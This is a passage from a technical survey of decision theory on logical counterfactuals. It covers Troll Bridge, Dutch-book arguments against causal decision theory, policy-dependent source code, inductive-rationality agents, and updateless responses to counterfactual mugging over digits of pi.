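Eisenstat also identifies the step in the proof that seems to go wrong. This step supposes that the agent takes action 1 and infers that the agent's search must have found a proof. The inference is valid but "causally backwards", because the search causes the action. In a causal graph, an intervention prevents such reasoning by cutting the arrows that lead into the action. Eisenstat's example shows that we would need a similar operation for proofs, but he knew of no good one.

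### Is the agent making a mistake?

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* restated the agent's reasoning in a way that sounds sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That would mean it has proved its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. The bridge would then blow up, so the agent decides not to cross. By the same reasoning, someone on the riverbank who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. Another commenter concluded that the agent's conditionals are right for an observer to use but wrong for the agent to use while deciding.

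Demski objects that the reasoning is circular, and compares it to a mistake in chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she then reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she rejects the winning move. During the discussion, Demski conceded that the player's expectation of more mistakes is reasonable if she already has evidence that she tends to make moves like this on bad days, and unreasonable only if she has no other grounds for thinking the move is bad. Demski also allowed that the agent that acts only on proofs might be reasoning sensibly, and based the objection mainly on the probabilistic agent, which could have crossed as a calculated risk.

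Another commenter imagined the agent defending itself by arguing that if its code implies it won't cross, and it crosses anyway, then PA is inconsistent. In this sense, the agent controls whether PA is consistent, but so does everything else. For example, a rolling ball would make PA inconsistent if it stopped and also kept rolling. We dismiss such possibilities because we trust PA, but an agent that reasons in PA can't prove that this trust is justified.

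Demski replied that PA easily proves that no ball both stops and keeps rolling, so the agent can rule this out without knowing whether PA is consistent. He had no direct objection to the claim about control. He complained that the agent expects an explosion only because it expects one, and that it loses money as a result. He thinks the dispute depends almost entirely on whether the agent is unreasonable to believe that it controls PA's consistency.

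The defence shows that the agent has made no logical error, since C is true because the agent never crosses. But in the five-and-ten problem, the agent's belief that taking the $10 would bring it nothing was also true, because it never took the $10, and it still chose badly. The probabilistic agent also chooses badly by its own standards, since it would get 10 if it crossed because it expected to get 10.

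We could also tell the agent to stop thinking before it finds the proof, as one commenter said they would do themselves. But it is hard to know when to stop. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, and Demski points out that a reasoner's early conclusions tend to be poor.

### A bet against causal decision theory

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that an agent would be open to a Dutch book if it stopped using conditional expectations, which is the obvious response to Troll Bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this kind of argument to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned in passing that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability could be made to lose money.

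Demski's argument relies on the fact that an agent bets according to its conditional expectations but, if it follows CDT, chooses according to its counterfactual ones. Suppose that an agent in Newcomb's problem is 99% sure that it will take both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the probability that box B is full is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198. CDT therefore values taking one box at $19,800, while the conditional expectation is still $990,000. A bookmaker can exploit the difference:

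1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a contract for $2,000. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays its winnings minus $19,800. (If this is negative, the agent owes the difference.) If the agent takes both boxes, the contract is void.
2. The agent values the contract at 0.01 × ($990,000 − $19,800) = $9,702, so it buys.
3. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $1,000.
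4. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it took one box, it would expect to win $19,800, so the contract would be worth nothing on average. If it took both, the contract would be void. Either way, it prefers to sell.

The agent has lost $1,000 whatever it does, and it learned nothing new between buying and selling. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a related Dutch book and a single choice in which a follower of CDT loses money on average.

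The argument assumes that the agent doesn't expect the contract to influence its choice, and that it thinks it might take one box. If it were certain of taking both, it would pay nothing for the contract. So the argument doesn't apply to actions the agent has ruled out, or to a supposition like f(3) = 10 once the agent knows that f(3) is 5. It applies to the probabilistic agent at the bridge because that agent can't be certain that it won't cross.

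### Matching expectations without calculating them

Demski describes an inferential theory of counterfactuals, according to which we find out what an action would lead to by adding it to what we know and working out what follows. EDT does this with probabilities, and proof-based decision theory does it with axioms. Demski thinks the theory is probably wrong because of Troll Bridge. An agent that has proved that crossing leads to disaster will infer disaster when it adds "I cross" to what it knows.

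The subjective theory, which Eisenstat favoured for a time, is based on an analogy with probability. The rules of probability require a person's beliefs to fit together, for example by making the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1, but they don't specify how likely rain is. Similarly, there may be rules that a rational agent's answers must obey, but no single correct answer about what would have happened if the agent had crossed. The agent can then keep expecting 10 from crossing even if it has proved that crossing yields −10.

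Demski writes C(A|B) for "if B were the case, A would be the case", and gives one basic axiom:

C(A|B) & B → A

One axiom for counterfactuals is that if B is true, and A would be true if B were, then A is true. This lets an agent test its beliefs about an action by taking it. If it believes that it would get 10 by crossing, and it crosses and gets −10, its belief was false. But the axiom is trivially satisfied whenever B is false, so it permits any belief about what the bill would have been if f(3) had been 10.

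Demski calls the version with few further rules "permissive", and rejects it because of the Dutch book. This version can also prevent an agent from learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces a small version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box contains $1, and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the opaque box if the agent will take only that box. The agent believes that its choice has no effect on what is in the boxes. When it takes only the opaque box, it gets $10 and concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. When it takes both, it gets $1 and concludes that it would have got nothing by taking only the opaque box. Both conclusions are consistent with the axiom, and experience will never refute them.

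Demski's own proposal combines parts of both theories. Further rules would make an agent's counterfactual expectations converge on its conditional ones as it gains experience, but the agent would not calculate them from the conditional ones. Suppose such an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both 10. The Troll Bridge proof begins by supposing that PA proves that crossing yields −10. Under that supposition, the agent's conditional expectation falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent might therefore cross because crossing looks good, in which case the troll leaves the bridge alone. The proof then fails, so the agent's conditional expectation stays at 10 and a bookmaker has no difference between the two expectations to exploit.

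A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish any agent that reasons differently from EDT, and agents that follow EDT don't cross. No agent could then cross safely, so staying would not be a mistake.

The proposal shows that an agent could consistently cross, but Demski had not worked out how the agent would arrive at the right expectations. One idea was to add more axioms. Another, which Demski admitted "sounds like a huge hack", was a new kind of conditional bet. The bookmaker refunds this bet if the condition turns out false, and its price doesn't respond to a proof that the condition implies a particular result. The prices of ordinary conditional bets do respond to such proofs, which is how the Troll Bridge argument affects them.

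A commenter also doubted that separating the two kinds of expectation would be enough. The agent might work out its counterfactuals in another system of reasoning that resembles ordinary logic, but a troll could then blow up the bridge if that system is inconsistent, and the same proof would work inside it. Demski proposed keeping the system too weak to support the proof. He conceded that an agent with the wrong initial beliefs could still come to reason in the troublesome way, and that he had no principle for ruling this out as irrational. The commenter pointed out that an agent that starts out expecting −10 from crossing and keeps expecting it never tests its belief but is still right, because the bridge would blow up if it crossed.

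Demski's post called the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", provided the mathematics worked out. One reader later offered to write up their own theory, under which the agent would cross the bridge, but nobody seems to have published a full construction. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results on a related problem from the 2021 list, namely when an agent that maximises expected utility will preserve its own way of making decisions over time.

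## Can an agent decide well without counterlogicals?

Demski's proposals for Troll Bridge keep counterfactuals but change the rules for believing them. Other researchers have tried to avoid supposing anything impossible. Their agents either suppose something possible instead or learn only from the actions they take. All of these agents can take one box in Newcomb's problem, but each needs something settled in advance to do so.

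### Whichever algorithm I turn out to have

There are eight planets. "If the number of planets had been odd" describes a possible situation, since there could have been nine, but "if eight had been odd" does not. This is because "the number of planets" refers to different numbers in different circumstances, while "eight" always refers to the same one.

Kocurek points out that "my decision algorithm" can be read either way. Defenders of FDT use it like "eight", to name the particular function the agent actually computes, and that function could not have had a different output. But the phrase can also mean whichever algorithm the agent has in the situation under discussion. On this reading, "if my decision algorithm had chosen one box" describes a possible situation, in which the agent may run a different algorithm.

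The verdicts stay the same. If the agent had run an algorithm that takes one box, the predictor would very probably have recognised this and filled box B, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem the agent still smokes, because running a different algorithm would not have changed its arteries. Kocurek favours CDT and grants these verdicts for the sake of argument. The contingent reading also suits people, who rarely know what algorithm describes their decisions.

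However, the result for Newcomb's problem depends on when the algorithm differs. As Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out, swapping the agent's algorithm after the predictor has modelled it leaves the prediction unchanged. To get FDT's answer, we have to imagine that the agent already had the other algorithm when the predictor modelled it. That is a natural way to imagine being a different kind of agent, but it requires deciding how much of the past to change.

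The contingent reading gives no escape to an agent that meets a condition Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the function the agent actually computes, and let "mine" stand for whichever function it has in a given situation. The condition is that, for any choice a,

P(mine = δ || mine chooses a) = P(mine = δ || δ chooses a) = 1.

The double bar means "on the supposition that it had been the case that". An agent that meets this condition remains certain that its algorithm is δ even when it supposes that its algorithm chose differently. It therefore supposes that δ chose differently, which is impossible. Similarly, a shopkeeper who has never seen the billing code can suppose that it returned 10 for an input of 3 by supposing that the function is x + 7, but a programmer who has read the code and insists that it would still have been x + 2 has to suppose that 3 + 2 is 10.

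Kocurek thinks few people meet the condition. Someone might meet it after years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans, and so might a decision theorist who is certain of following a theory whatever it recommends. Programs that can read their own source code are better candidates, and FDT was developed with such programs in mind. But strictly, knowing its own code is not enough for an agent to meet the condition, because it can be certain that it runs δ and still think that, if it had chosen otherwise, it would have been running something else.

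### If I had chosen otherwise, I would have had different code

Taylor's theory of this kind is called policy-dependent source code. In the earlier example, a robot takes action X, reads its code and wonders about action Y. Its code determines its whole policy, so a robot that would take Y on reading this code must be running different code, and would have read that instead. The robot's observations of its own code therefore depend on what it would do after making them. This breaks the usual assumption that observations depend only on earlier actions.

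In Newcomb's problem, a robot that takes one box can reason that if it had taken both, it would have had two-boxing code. The predictor would have read that code and left box B empty. The robot has no reason to regret its choice, and it hasn't supposed anything contradictory.

Demski objects that imagining different code can mean imagining a very different world. Suppose an agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times and has learned to take the $10. To evaluate taking the $5, it considers the most probable world in which its code would take the $5 after all that experience. Programmers in that world might write such code because the five-and-ten problem hardly ever comes up, and the option that pays $5 here usually pays $100 there. The agent would then take the $5 in our world because that option usually pays $100 in the imagined one.

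Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed is stranger still, because we then have to imagine a program that correctly maximises its winnings and therefore takes the smaller bill. It is easier to believe that the program is not a maximiser. This is a fair point about which hypothesis is more probable, but the agent has to work out what taking the $5 would get it here.

Another participant suggested imagining code identical to the original except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as a way of applying the theory. This change keeps the rest of the world nearly normal, though something must have led the programmers to write the exception. But Taylor conceded that a special case in the code might count as a "stupid" reason for acting, which the troll at the bridge could punish.

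All these worlds are consistent, so the contradiction is gone. The agent still needs a rule for choosing among alternative programs, and the value it assigns to the $5 depends on that rule.

### No fact about what would have happened

Taylor had previously favoured a more radical view, counterfactual nonrealism. On this view there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. Before it acts, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what must follow if it takes each action. It then chooses the action that guarantees the highest expected payoff.

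The agent uses material conditionals, as in proof-based decision theory. If it knows that a perfect predictor has read its code, it can infer that it gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. It then takes one box without having to suppose anything it knows to be false.

These conditionals are informative only while the agent is uncertain. Once it knows that its code was bound to take one box, every conditional about taking both is trivially true. Someone who reviews the decision the next day and can run the code therefore can't use these conditionals to judge whether the agent chose well. This problem was one of Taylor's main reasons for turning to policy-dependent source code.

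An agent that becomes certain of its action too early can also fall for a spurious proof. Taylor thinks the view probably needs the chicken rule for this reason, which would make Troll Bridge a problem for it.

Demski would replace the material conditionals with conditional probabilities that the agent treats as basic rather than calculates as ratios. These could be defined even for an action with probability zero. Demski claims that such an agent could handle both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. But the agent's other beliefs would no longer determine the probabilities for actions it is certain not to take, so those probabilities would need another source.

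Nonrealism comes closest to dropping counterlogicals altogether. Under this view, once someone has computed f(3), there is no answer to what the bill would have been if f(3) had been 10. The drawback is that an agent must be ignorant of the right facts at the right time to decide well, and an agent that can read its own code may not be.

### Forgetting on purpose

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) proposes that an agent that knows too much should set aside some of its knowledge and compare the consistent situations that remain, called "raw counterfactuals". In FDT's terms, we replace f everywhere it runs, including in the predictor, with a similar function f′ that really does return a different output, instead of supposing that f itself returned it.

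The ordinary Newcomb's problem requires no forgetting. An outside observer can compare a world that contains a one-boxer with a world that contains a two-boxer, and see that the one-boxer is richer. On this view, CDT's interventions are a shortcut. They model a person who has been a defector all along but magically cooperates at the last moment. This avoids having to work out a different past, and it causes no problems unless the past contains a predictor.

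Forgetting becomes necessary when the boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect. An agent that can see $1,000,000 in box B must be a one-boxer, so only one action is consistent with what it knows. Chris_Leong therefore has it forget both what it will do and what it sees. This leaves two kinds of world: one where the agent sees a full box, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000, and one where it sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. So it should take one box.

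A two-boxer never sees a full box, but to say what the predictor does with such an agent, we need to know how the agent would respond to seeing one. Chris_Leong answers that the predictor can simulate the agent's response to an input describing the scene, even if the scene could not occur.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets that it tries to maximise its winnings. It remembers only that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. It compares all the values of p and finds that p = 0 pays best. The agent cannot construct a spurious proof about the $10, because it no longer knows the facts about itself that such a proof would use. Chris_Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten.

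An agent that forgets too much about itself may be unable to compare its options. Suppose that after choosing from the transparent boxes, one-boxers get a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers get a choice between nothing and $10,000,000. If the agent has forgotten that it likes money, it can't tell whether taking both boxes leads to a total of $1,000 or $10,001,000. Chris_Leong's solution is to compare plans that cover all the choices. The best plan is to take both boxes and then the $10,000,000.

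Chris_Leong suggests that there is no decision problem if no erasure produces consistent alternatives. The greater difficulty may be that several erasures do. For the bill, we could forget the number in the code and remember only that f adds something to its input. In the worlds where f(3) = 10, f adds 7, so f(4) is 11. We could instead remember the code and forget the input. In the worlds where f returns 10, someone typed 8, and f(4) is still 6. Both sets of worlds are consistent, so we can't use consistency to choose between them. Chris_Leong leaves open how similar f′ must be to f, and describes the proposal as informal.

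An earlier post by Chris_Leong, *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, argues that the answer depends on what the agent knows more than on the physical situation. Two players each choose A or B. Both get 10 if both choose A, and otherwise both get nothing. Player 1 is going to choose A. Someone tells player 2 one of two things:

- "You will make the same choice as player 1."
- "Player 1 will choose A."

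Player 2 chooses A either way, so both statements are true. But when player 2 considers choosing B, player 1's choice changes too if the first message was sent, and stays at A if the second was. Apart from the message, the two situations are physically identical.

The example shows that what an agent holds fixed can depend on what it has been told. But this is harmless only for certain payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who hears "you will both make the same choice" should cooperate, while one who hears "the other player will cooperate" does better by defecting. To choose which fact to disregard, an agent that knows both must again decide whether the other player's choice depends on its own.

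### Learning only from what happens

The remaining approaches replace the single decision with a long series. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that picks an option in each round and gets a reward between 0 and 1. Their theory defines a reward only for the option the agent picks.

One of their examples shows why they avoid such rewards. A safe option pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in that round, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the risky option always gets 0, so it should choose the safe one. But researchers who study learning often judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more another option would have paid. By this measure the safe agent loses 0.5 in every round, because the risky option would have paid 1. That figure assumes the agent takes the risky option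 while its program returns the safe one, which is the same kind of impossible combination that CDT considers in Newcomb's problem.

Instead of regret, the theory uses hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent makes a choice and also estimates its own reward. It counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

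- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the total by which rewards fall short of promises on those tests grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an auction produces such an agent for any set of hypotheses that a program can list, provided they all run within a common time limit. Each hypothesis can bid no more than its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so one that has lost everything can eventually bid again, but the average amount handed out per round shrinks towards zero. The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses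 themselves.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a hypothesis that recommends taking one box and promises $1,000,000 always delivers that amount. (We can rescale the money to fit between 0 and 1.) The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so the agent's estimate must be at least $1,000,000 in all later rounds. Because the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it has to earn that much, which it can do only by taking one box almost every time. A rival hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and promises $1,001,000 collects only $1,000 whenever it wins the auction, and soon has nothing left to bid.

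More generally, suppose that in each round the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, and can efficiently calculate that amount. Then, by the theorem, the agent's average reward will, in the limit, be at least the average of those amounts. If the options' payoffs vary in ways the agent can't predict, a related theorem guarantees at least their mean. For a predictor that is right 99% of the time and whose errors are unpredictable, that mean is $990,000.

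This theory does not need counterlogicals, because no one has to work out what two boxes would have paid in a round when the agent took one. But the agent has to take both boxes now and then to find out what they pay, and it must also test hypotheses that recommend disastrous actions, though more and more rarely. The guarantees hold only in the long run and do not cover a choice that an agent faces once. They also require that taking one box pays every time the agent does it. A predictor that extrapolated from the agent's past choices would leave box B empty the first few times the agent took one box, and the argument would no longer apply.

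The theory also doesn't determine much about how such agents play against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could secure alone, some pair of their agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can secure a payoff of 1 by defecting, some pairs therefore cooperate nearly always, and others defect in 99 rounds out of 100.

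### Treating one's own choice as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis is a complete "universe" that contains both the agent and its surroundings. The agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in after each action, as it does after each observation. It chooses its actions as EDT recommends. Meulemans and colleagues leave FDT aside, partly because they find it hard to formalise for sequences of decisions.

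An agent like this can learn about other agents from its own behaviour, because two agents may run the same program or have arrived at similar strategies. If it thinks the predictor in Newcomb's problem reasons as it does, it treats taking only box B as evidence that the box is full, so it takes only box B.

Their main theorem about repeated games assumes a "grain of uncertainty" and a "grain of truth". The grain of uncertainty means that the agent gives every possible history, including every action of its own, a probability above zero, so conditioning on an action never produces 0/0. The grain of truth means that the agent's probability for any sequence of events is at least some fixed fraction of the true probability. This holds if the agent gives some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself.

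Suppose all the players meet these assumptions, can see one another's past moves and always choose the best response to their beliefs. Then for any small number ε, there is a probability above 1 − ε that they eventually reach what Meulemans and colleagues call an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player does the best it can by its own beliefs, and those beliefs predict what happens to within ε.

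Whether such agents cooperate depends on their initial beliefs. In one example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same pool. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent does better to cooperate when its probability that the other is a copy exceeds one half.

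Let m be the probability that a policy from the pool would defect forever against an opponent that does the same. The agents end up cooperating if α is greater than m/(1 + m), and defect forever otherwise. Suppose the agents are exact copies and m is 0.1, which makes the threshold about 0.091. If α is 0.1, the agents begin by defecting. Each matching move raises the probability they assign to being copies until it passes one half, and from then on they cooperate. If α is 0.05, that probability never rises above about 0.35, so they defect forever.

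Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity, because a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to take similarity seriously, but it has to outweigh everything else in the agent's starting beliefs.

The old problem returns in the limit where the agents are certain that they will cooperate. To check that cooperating is best, each needs to know what would follow if it defected, but defecting now has probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues define the answer using a sequence of beliefs in which defecting has a small probability that shrinks towards zero. Suppose every belief in the sequence puts the remaining probability on both agents defecting. Then defecting would bring 1, and cooperating is better. If nearly all of the remaining probability is instead on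 one agent defecting while the other cooperates, defecting would bring 3 and is better, even though both sequences end in the same certainty that both agents cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues add a "dependency distribution" to define a version of the equilibrium that doesn't rest on each agent's private beliefs. This distribution specifies how likely various universes are when an agent does something it was certain not to do, and it comes from outside the agents, for example from a designer or from facts about their kinship. They acknowledge that evaluating such counterfactuals requires assumptions. Someone still has to supply the distribution, which plays the same role as the arrows in FDT's graph.

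When there is no such restriction and agents are also unsure what rewards their actions bring, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies, in any environment, are a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. Taking the $5 every day could be one of those policies.

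## Should an agent pay for what it would have gained had a logical fact been otherwise?

In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, an agent's winnings can depend on what it would have done had a coin landed the other way, whereas in Newcomb's problem they depend on what it actually does. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she thinks it would have paid on tails.

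Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen tails, paying simply costs it $100. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse at that point, although before the toss they would gladly have bound themselves to pay. An updateless agent pays, because it chooses its policy from the standpoint it had before it saw the coin.

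Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with a digit of π. The predictor asks for $100 if the 10,000th decimal digit is even. If it is odd, she gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can give each parity a probability of 0.5, so paying is again worth $4,950. The digit is 8, so for an agent that knows this, paying is worth −$100 and winning the prize was never possible. An agent that pays despite knowing the digit is logically updateless.

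The figure of $4,950 assumes that the predictor would have offered the game whatever the digit was. If she offered it only when she knew the digit was even, she could collect $100 from every agent that pays. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, one participant avoided this problem by having the predictor toss a coin to decide whether to ask for money when the digit is even or when it is odd.

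Knowing exactly what would happen if it paid would not give an agent a reason to pay. Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* describes an agent with a fully reliable theory of the consequences of its actions. According to that theory, paying would leave the agent $100 poorer, since the digit is 8 and paying can't make it odd. Any reason to pay has to come from the agent's earlier ignorance of the digit. The counterlogical arises for the predictor, which has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even when it is in fact odd.

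### What the predictor has to falsify

In the coin version, the way the coin landed is an input to the agent's code. When it lands heads, the predictor can run the code on the input "tails", which is an ordinary computation like f(8). A digit of π is not an input. Take the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5, and an agent that pays only if the digit is odd:

```
def agent():
    if digit_of_pi(10001) % 2 == 1:
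        return "pay"
    return "refuse"
```

This code returns "pay" only because the digit is odd. Nesov proposes that the predictor replace the test in the second line with "False". The altered program returns "refuse", so she keeps her $10,000. The change introduces no contradiction, because the result is a valid program that differs from the original.

Altering the calculation is easy here because it appears in one visible place. Martín Soto considers an agent that calculates the digit's parity in its head. If the predictor only tells a simulated copy of this agent that the digit is even, the copy can notice that this is false and may conclude that it is in a simulation. To prevent this, the predictor must also falsify the copy's calculation. Soto finds no principled way to say which part of a computation calculates the parity.

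One reply is that some part of the agent must be calculating the digit, so the question has an answer even if it is hard to find. But an agent may calculate the digit in several ways and compare the results, or use the same steps for other purposes. A commenter on Nesov's post asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone using ordinary long multiplication would get 38, but someone working in binary would still get 39 because they never multiply 3 by 3. Nesov asked "Which 3*3?", since one can only alter a particular step in a particular system. He thinks the meaning of the question identifies the right step, even in code deliberately made hard to read.

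Another commenter asked whether the agent should also pay if the predictor used the number 0 instead of a digit of π, and how the predictor would work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that this change would be much harder to make because so much else depends on 0 being even. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a digit had a different parity, because it depends on how the predictor's code makes the change. The commenter argued that an agent that knew this code could rewrite itself to win the prize, but that no decision rule would be stable against all predictors, since they could make the change in different ways.

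The predictor can find an objective answer to what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even, by running the agent's code on that message. So if the agent cannot check the message, the digit works just like the coin.

Participants in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that the predictor look for proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and believe whichever has the shorter proof. This is essentially the conjecture by Garrabrant that Eisenstat refuted. She also learns little from comparing proofs if there is a short proof that the digit is odd, as with f(3) = 10. The agent could then lose $10,000 because of a fact about π unrelated to its policy.

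### Beliefs with no earlier state to return to

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that an agent can have trouble even when the predictor knows exactly what it would do. In his example, the agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, while the predictor considers both equally likely. The agent takes either 5 or 10 points. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large bonus, say 100 points, provided the predictor expects it to take 5 points when the bit is 0.

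| Policy | Score if the bit is 0 | Score if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent that learns the bit and then consults a logical inductor settles on the worse policy. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus to win, so 10 is better than 5. When the bit is 1, nothing the agent does now affects what it would have done if the bit had been 0. Exploration doesn't help, even though this predictor foresees the agent's random actions.

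Garrabrant thinks situations like this are common. People who have nothing to hide sometimes decline to answer a question, even though refusing can hurt them socially, so that their silence won't give them away when they do have a secret. Poker players face the same problem, because what they do with a weak hand affects how opponents interpret their bets with a strong one.

An agent with ordinary probabilities could solve the problem by going back to its prior, the probabilities it had before it saw the bit, and choosing the policy with the best average payoff. A logical inductor has no such prior, because it doesn't set its prices by conditioning a fixed starting distribution on what it learns.

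Garrabrant tried to use a universal inductor as a prior. This is roughly a logical inductor that receives no proofs and whose prices form a proper probability distribution at every stage. His agent had two parts. The first proved logical facts, and the second used the universal inductor to choose a policy, which assigned an action to every list of facts that the first part might output. The agent then applied this policy to the actual list.

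The construction failed because a universal inductor gives very little probability to the case the agent would need to take seriously, in which the digit of π is different. The inductor is uncertain about which axioms describe the world, but it can still predict the digits by recognising patterns. A short program generates all the digits of π. A sequence that matches π for 10,000 digits and then departs from it takes longer to describe, so the inductor assigns it a lower probability. Once a powerful inductor has seen enough of π, it therefore assigns high probability to the true digits that follow, even without being given the axioms of arithmetic.

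### An inductor that already knows the digit

An agent with an inductor like this may still do well in the mugging. Suppose it is almost certain of the digit when it chooses its policy. If the digit is odd, a policy of paying costs almost nothing, because the agent is nearly sure that nobody will really ask it to pay, so it adopts that policy and gets $10,000. If the digit is even, paying would cost $100 with almost no chance of a prize, so it refuses. Averaged over many digits, it gets $5,000, which is $50 more than an agent that always pays.

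This works only if the predictor doesn't alter what the simulated copy of the agent knows about π. A copy that knows the digit is odd will realize it is in a simulation when the predictor tells it the digit is even, and it will pay. If she also falsifies the copy's knowledge, the copy believes the digit is even and refuses to pay, so the real agent gets nothing.

The predictor would find it hard to falsify every calculation of π, because an inductor's traders include a great many programs for computing it. Some use obscure methods, work on encrypted numbers, or check their own results and report tampering. To deceive them all, she would have to alter more and more of mathematics. Suppose two agents behave identically in every situation that can really occur, but the predictor can find all the calculations of π in only the first. Then only the second gets the $10,000. One can conclude that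 the problem is unfair, since it rewards agents for how they think and not for what they do. On this view, agents that seem to care about impossible worlds are really trying to influence the predictor's calculation.

That conclusion doesn't cover a version in which the predictor makes her forecast early and doesn't have to suppose that any logical fact is false. Before anyone can calculate the digit, she estimates the probability q that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit turns out to be even. Once everyone can calculate it, the agent wins $10 with probability q if the digit is odd, and can choose whether to pay $1 if it is even. The predictor needs only an ordinary conditional probability, like the one for the bill before anyone had computed g(3). If she can tell that the agent will pay, its policy is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 beforehand, compared with nothing for an agent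 she knows will refuse. This seems the strongest case for logical updatelessness, because nobody has to describe an impossible world. But the policy still requires the agent to pay $1 after learning that the digit was always even.

An agent that accepts this argument should still use some of what it could learn. Suppose a predictor asks the agent for $1 if a bit is 0, and gives it $2 if the bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid had the bit been 0. The agent can look at a hint, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the bit three times out of four. If it pays whatever the hint is, it gains 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. If it pays only when the hint is 1, it gains 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. So it should look, as long as the predictor keeps the hint the same when she imagines the bit being different. If she would change the hint too, the agent does better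 to choose its policy without looking.

The agent should therefore use any facts that the predictor leaves unchanged, and choose a policy in advance for the rest. If the fact in question is a digit of π, the agent would have to know which other mathematical facts stay the same when the predictor changes the digit.

### Choosing a policy early

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes a more direct approach, using a single logical inductor at two stages:

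1. Run the inductor for a short time.
2. Use these early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs and returns an action.
3. Run the inductor for much longer, and do what the policy says.

If the digit is still unknown at step 1, a policy of paying looks best, and the agent pays even if it has calculated the digit by step 3. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that an agent with a good decision theory should pay in the mugging but calculate the digit when offered a plain bet on it. Demski's agent can do both, because the best early policy for a plain bet is to wait and bet according to its later beliefs.

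The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. An agent that works out the prediction before choosing will take both boxes whatever the prediction is, and a good predictor will expect this. An agent using the method chooses its policy at the early stage, when it doesn't yet know the prediction but can see that the predictor is likely to foresee its policy. It therefore chooses to take one box, and sticks to that choice after working out the prediction.

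It is hard to know when to end the first stage. The agent refuses to pay if the stage lasts long enough to calculate the digit. With a shorter stage, the agent pays even when the digit is easier to calculate, but it chooses its policy using cruder beliefs. Demski says to stop after the beliefs become sensible and before the agent learns the critical fact, but he offers no principled way to find that point. He calls the method a "dirty trick". A commenter asked why the agent shouldn't use an even earlier stage to choose how to use this one, but then one would have to decide when to end that stage too.

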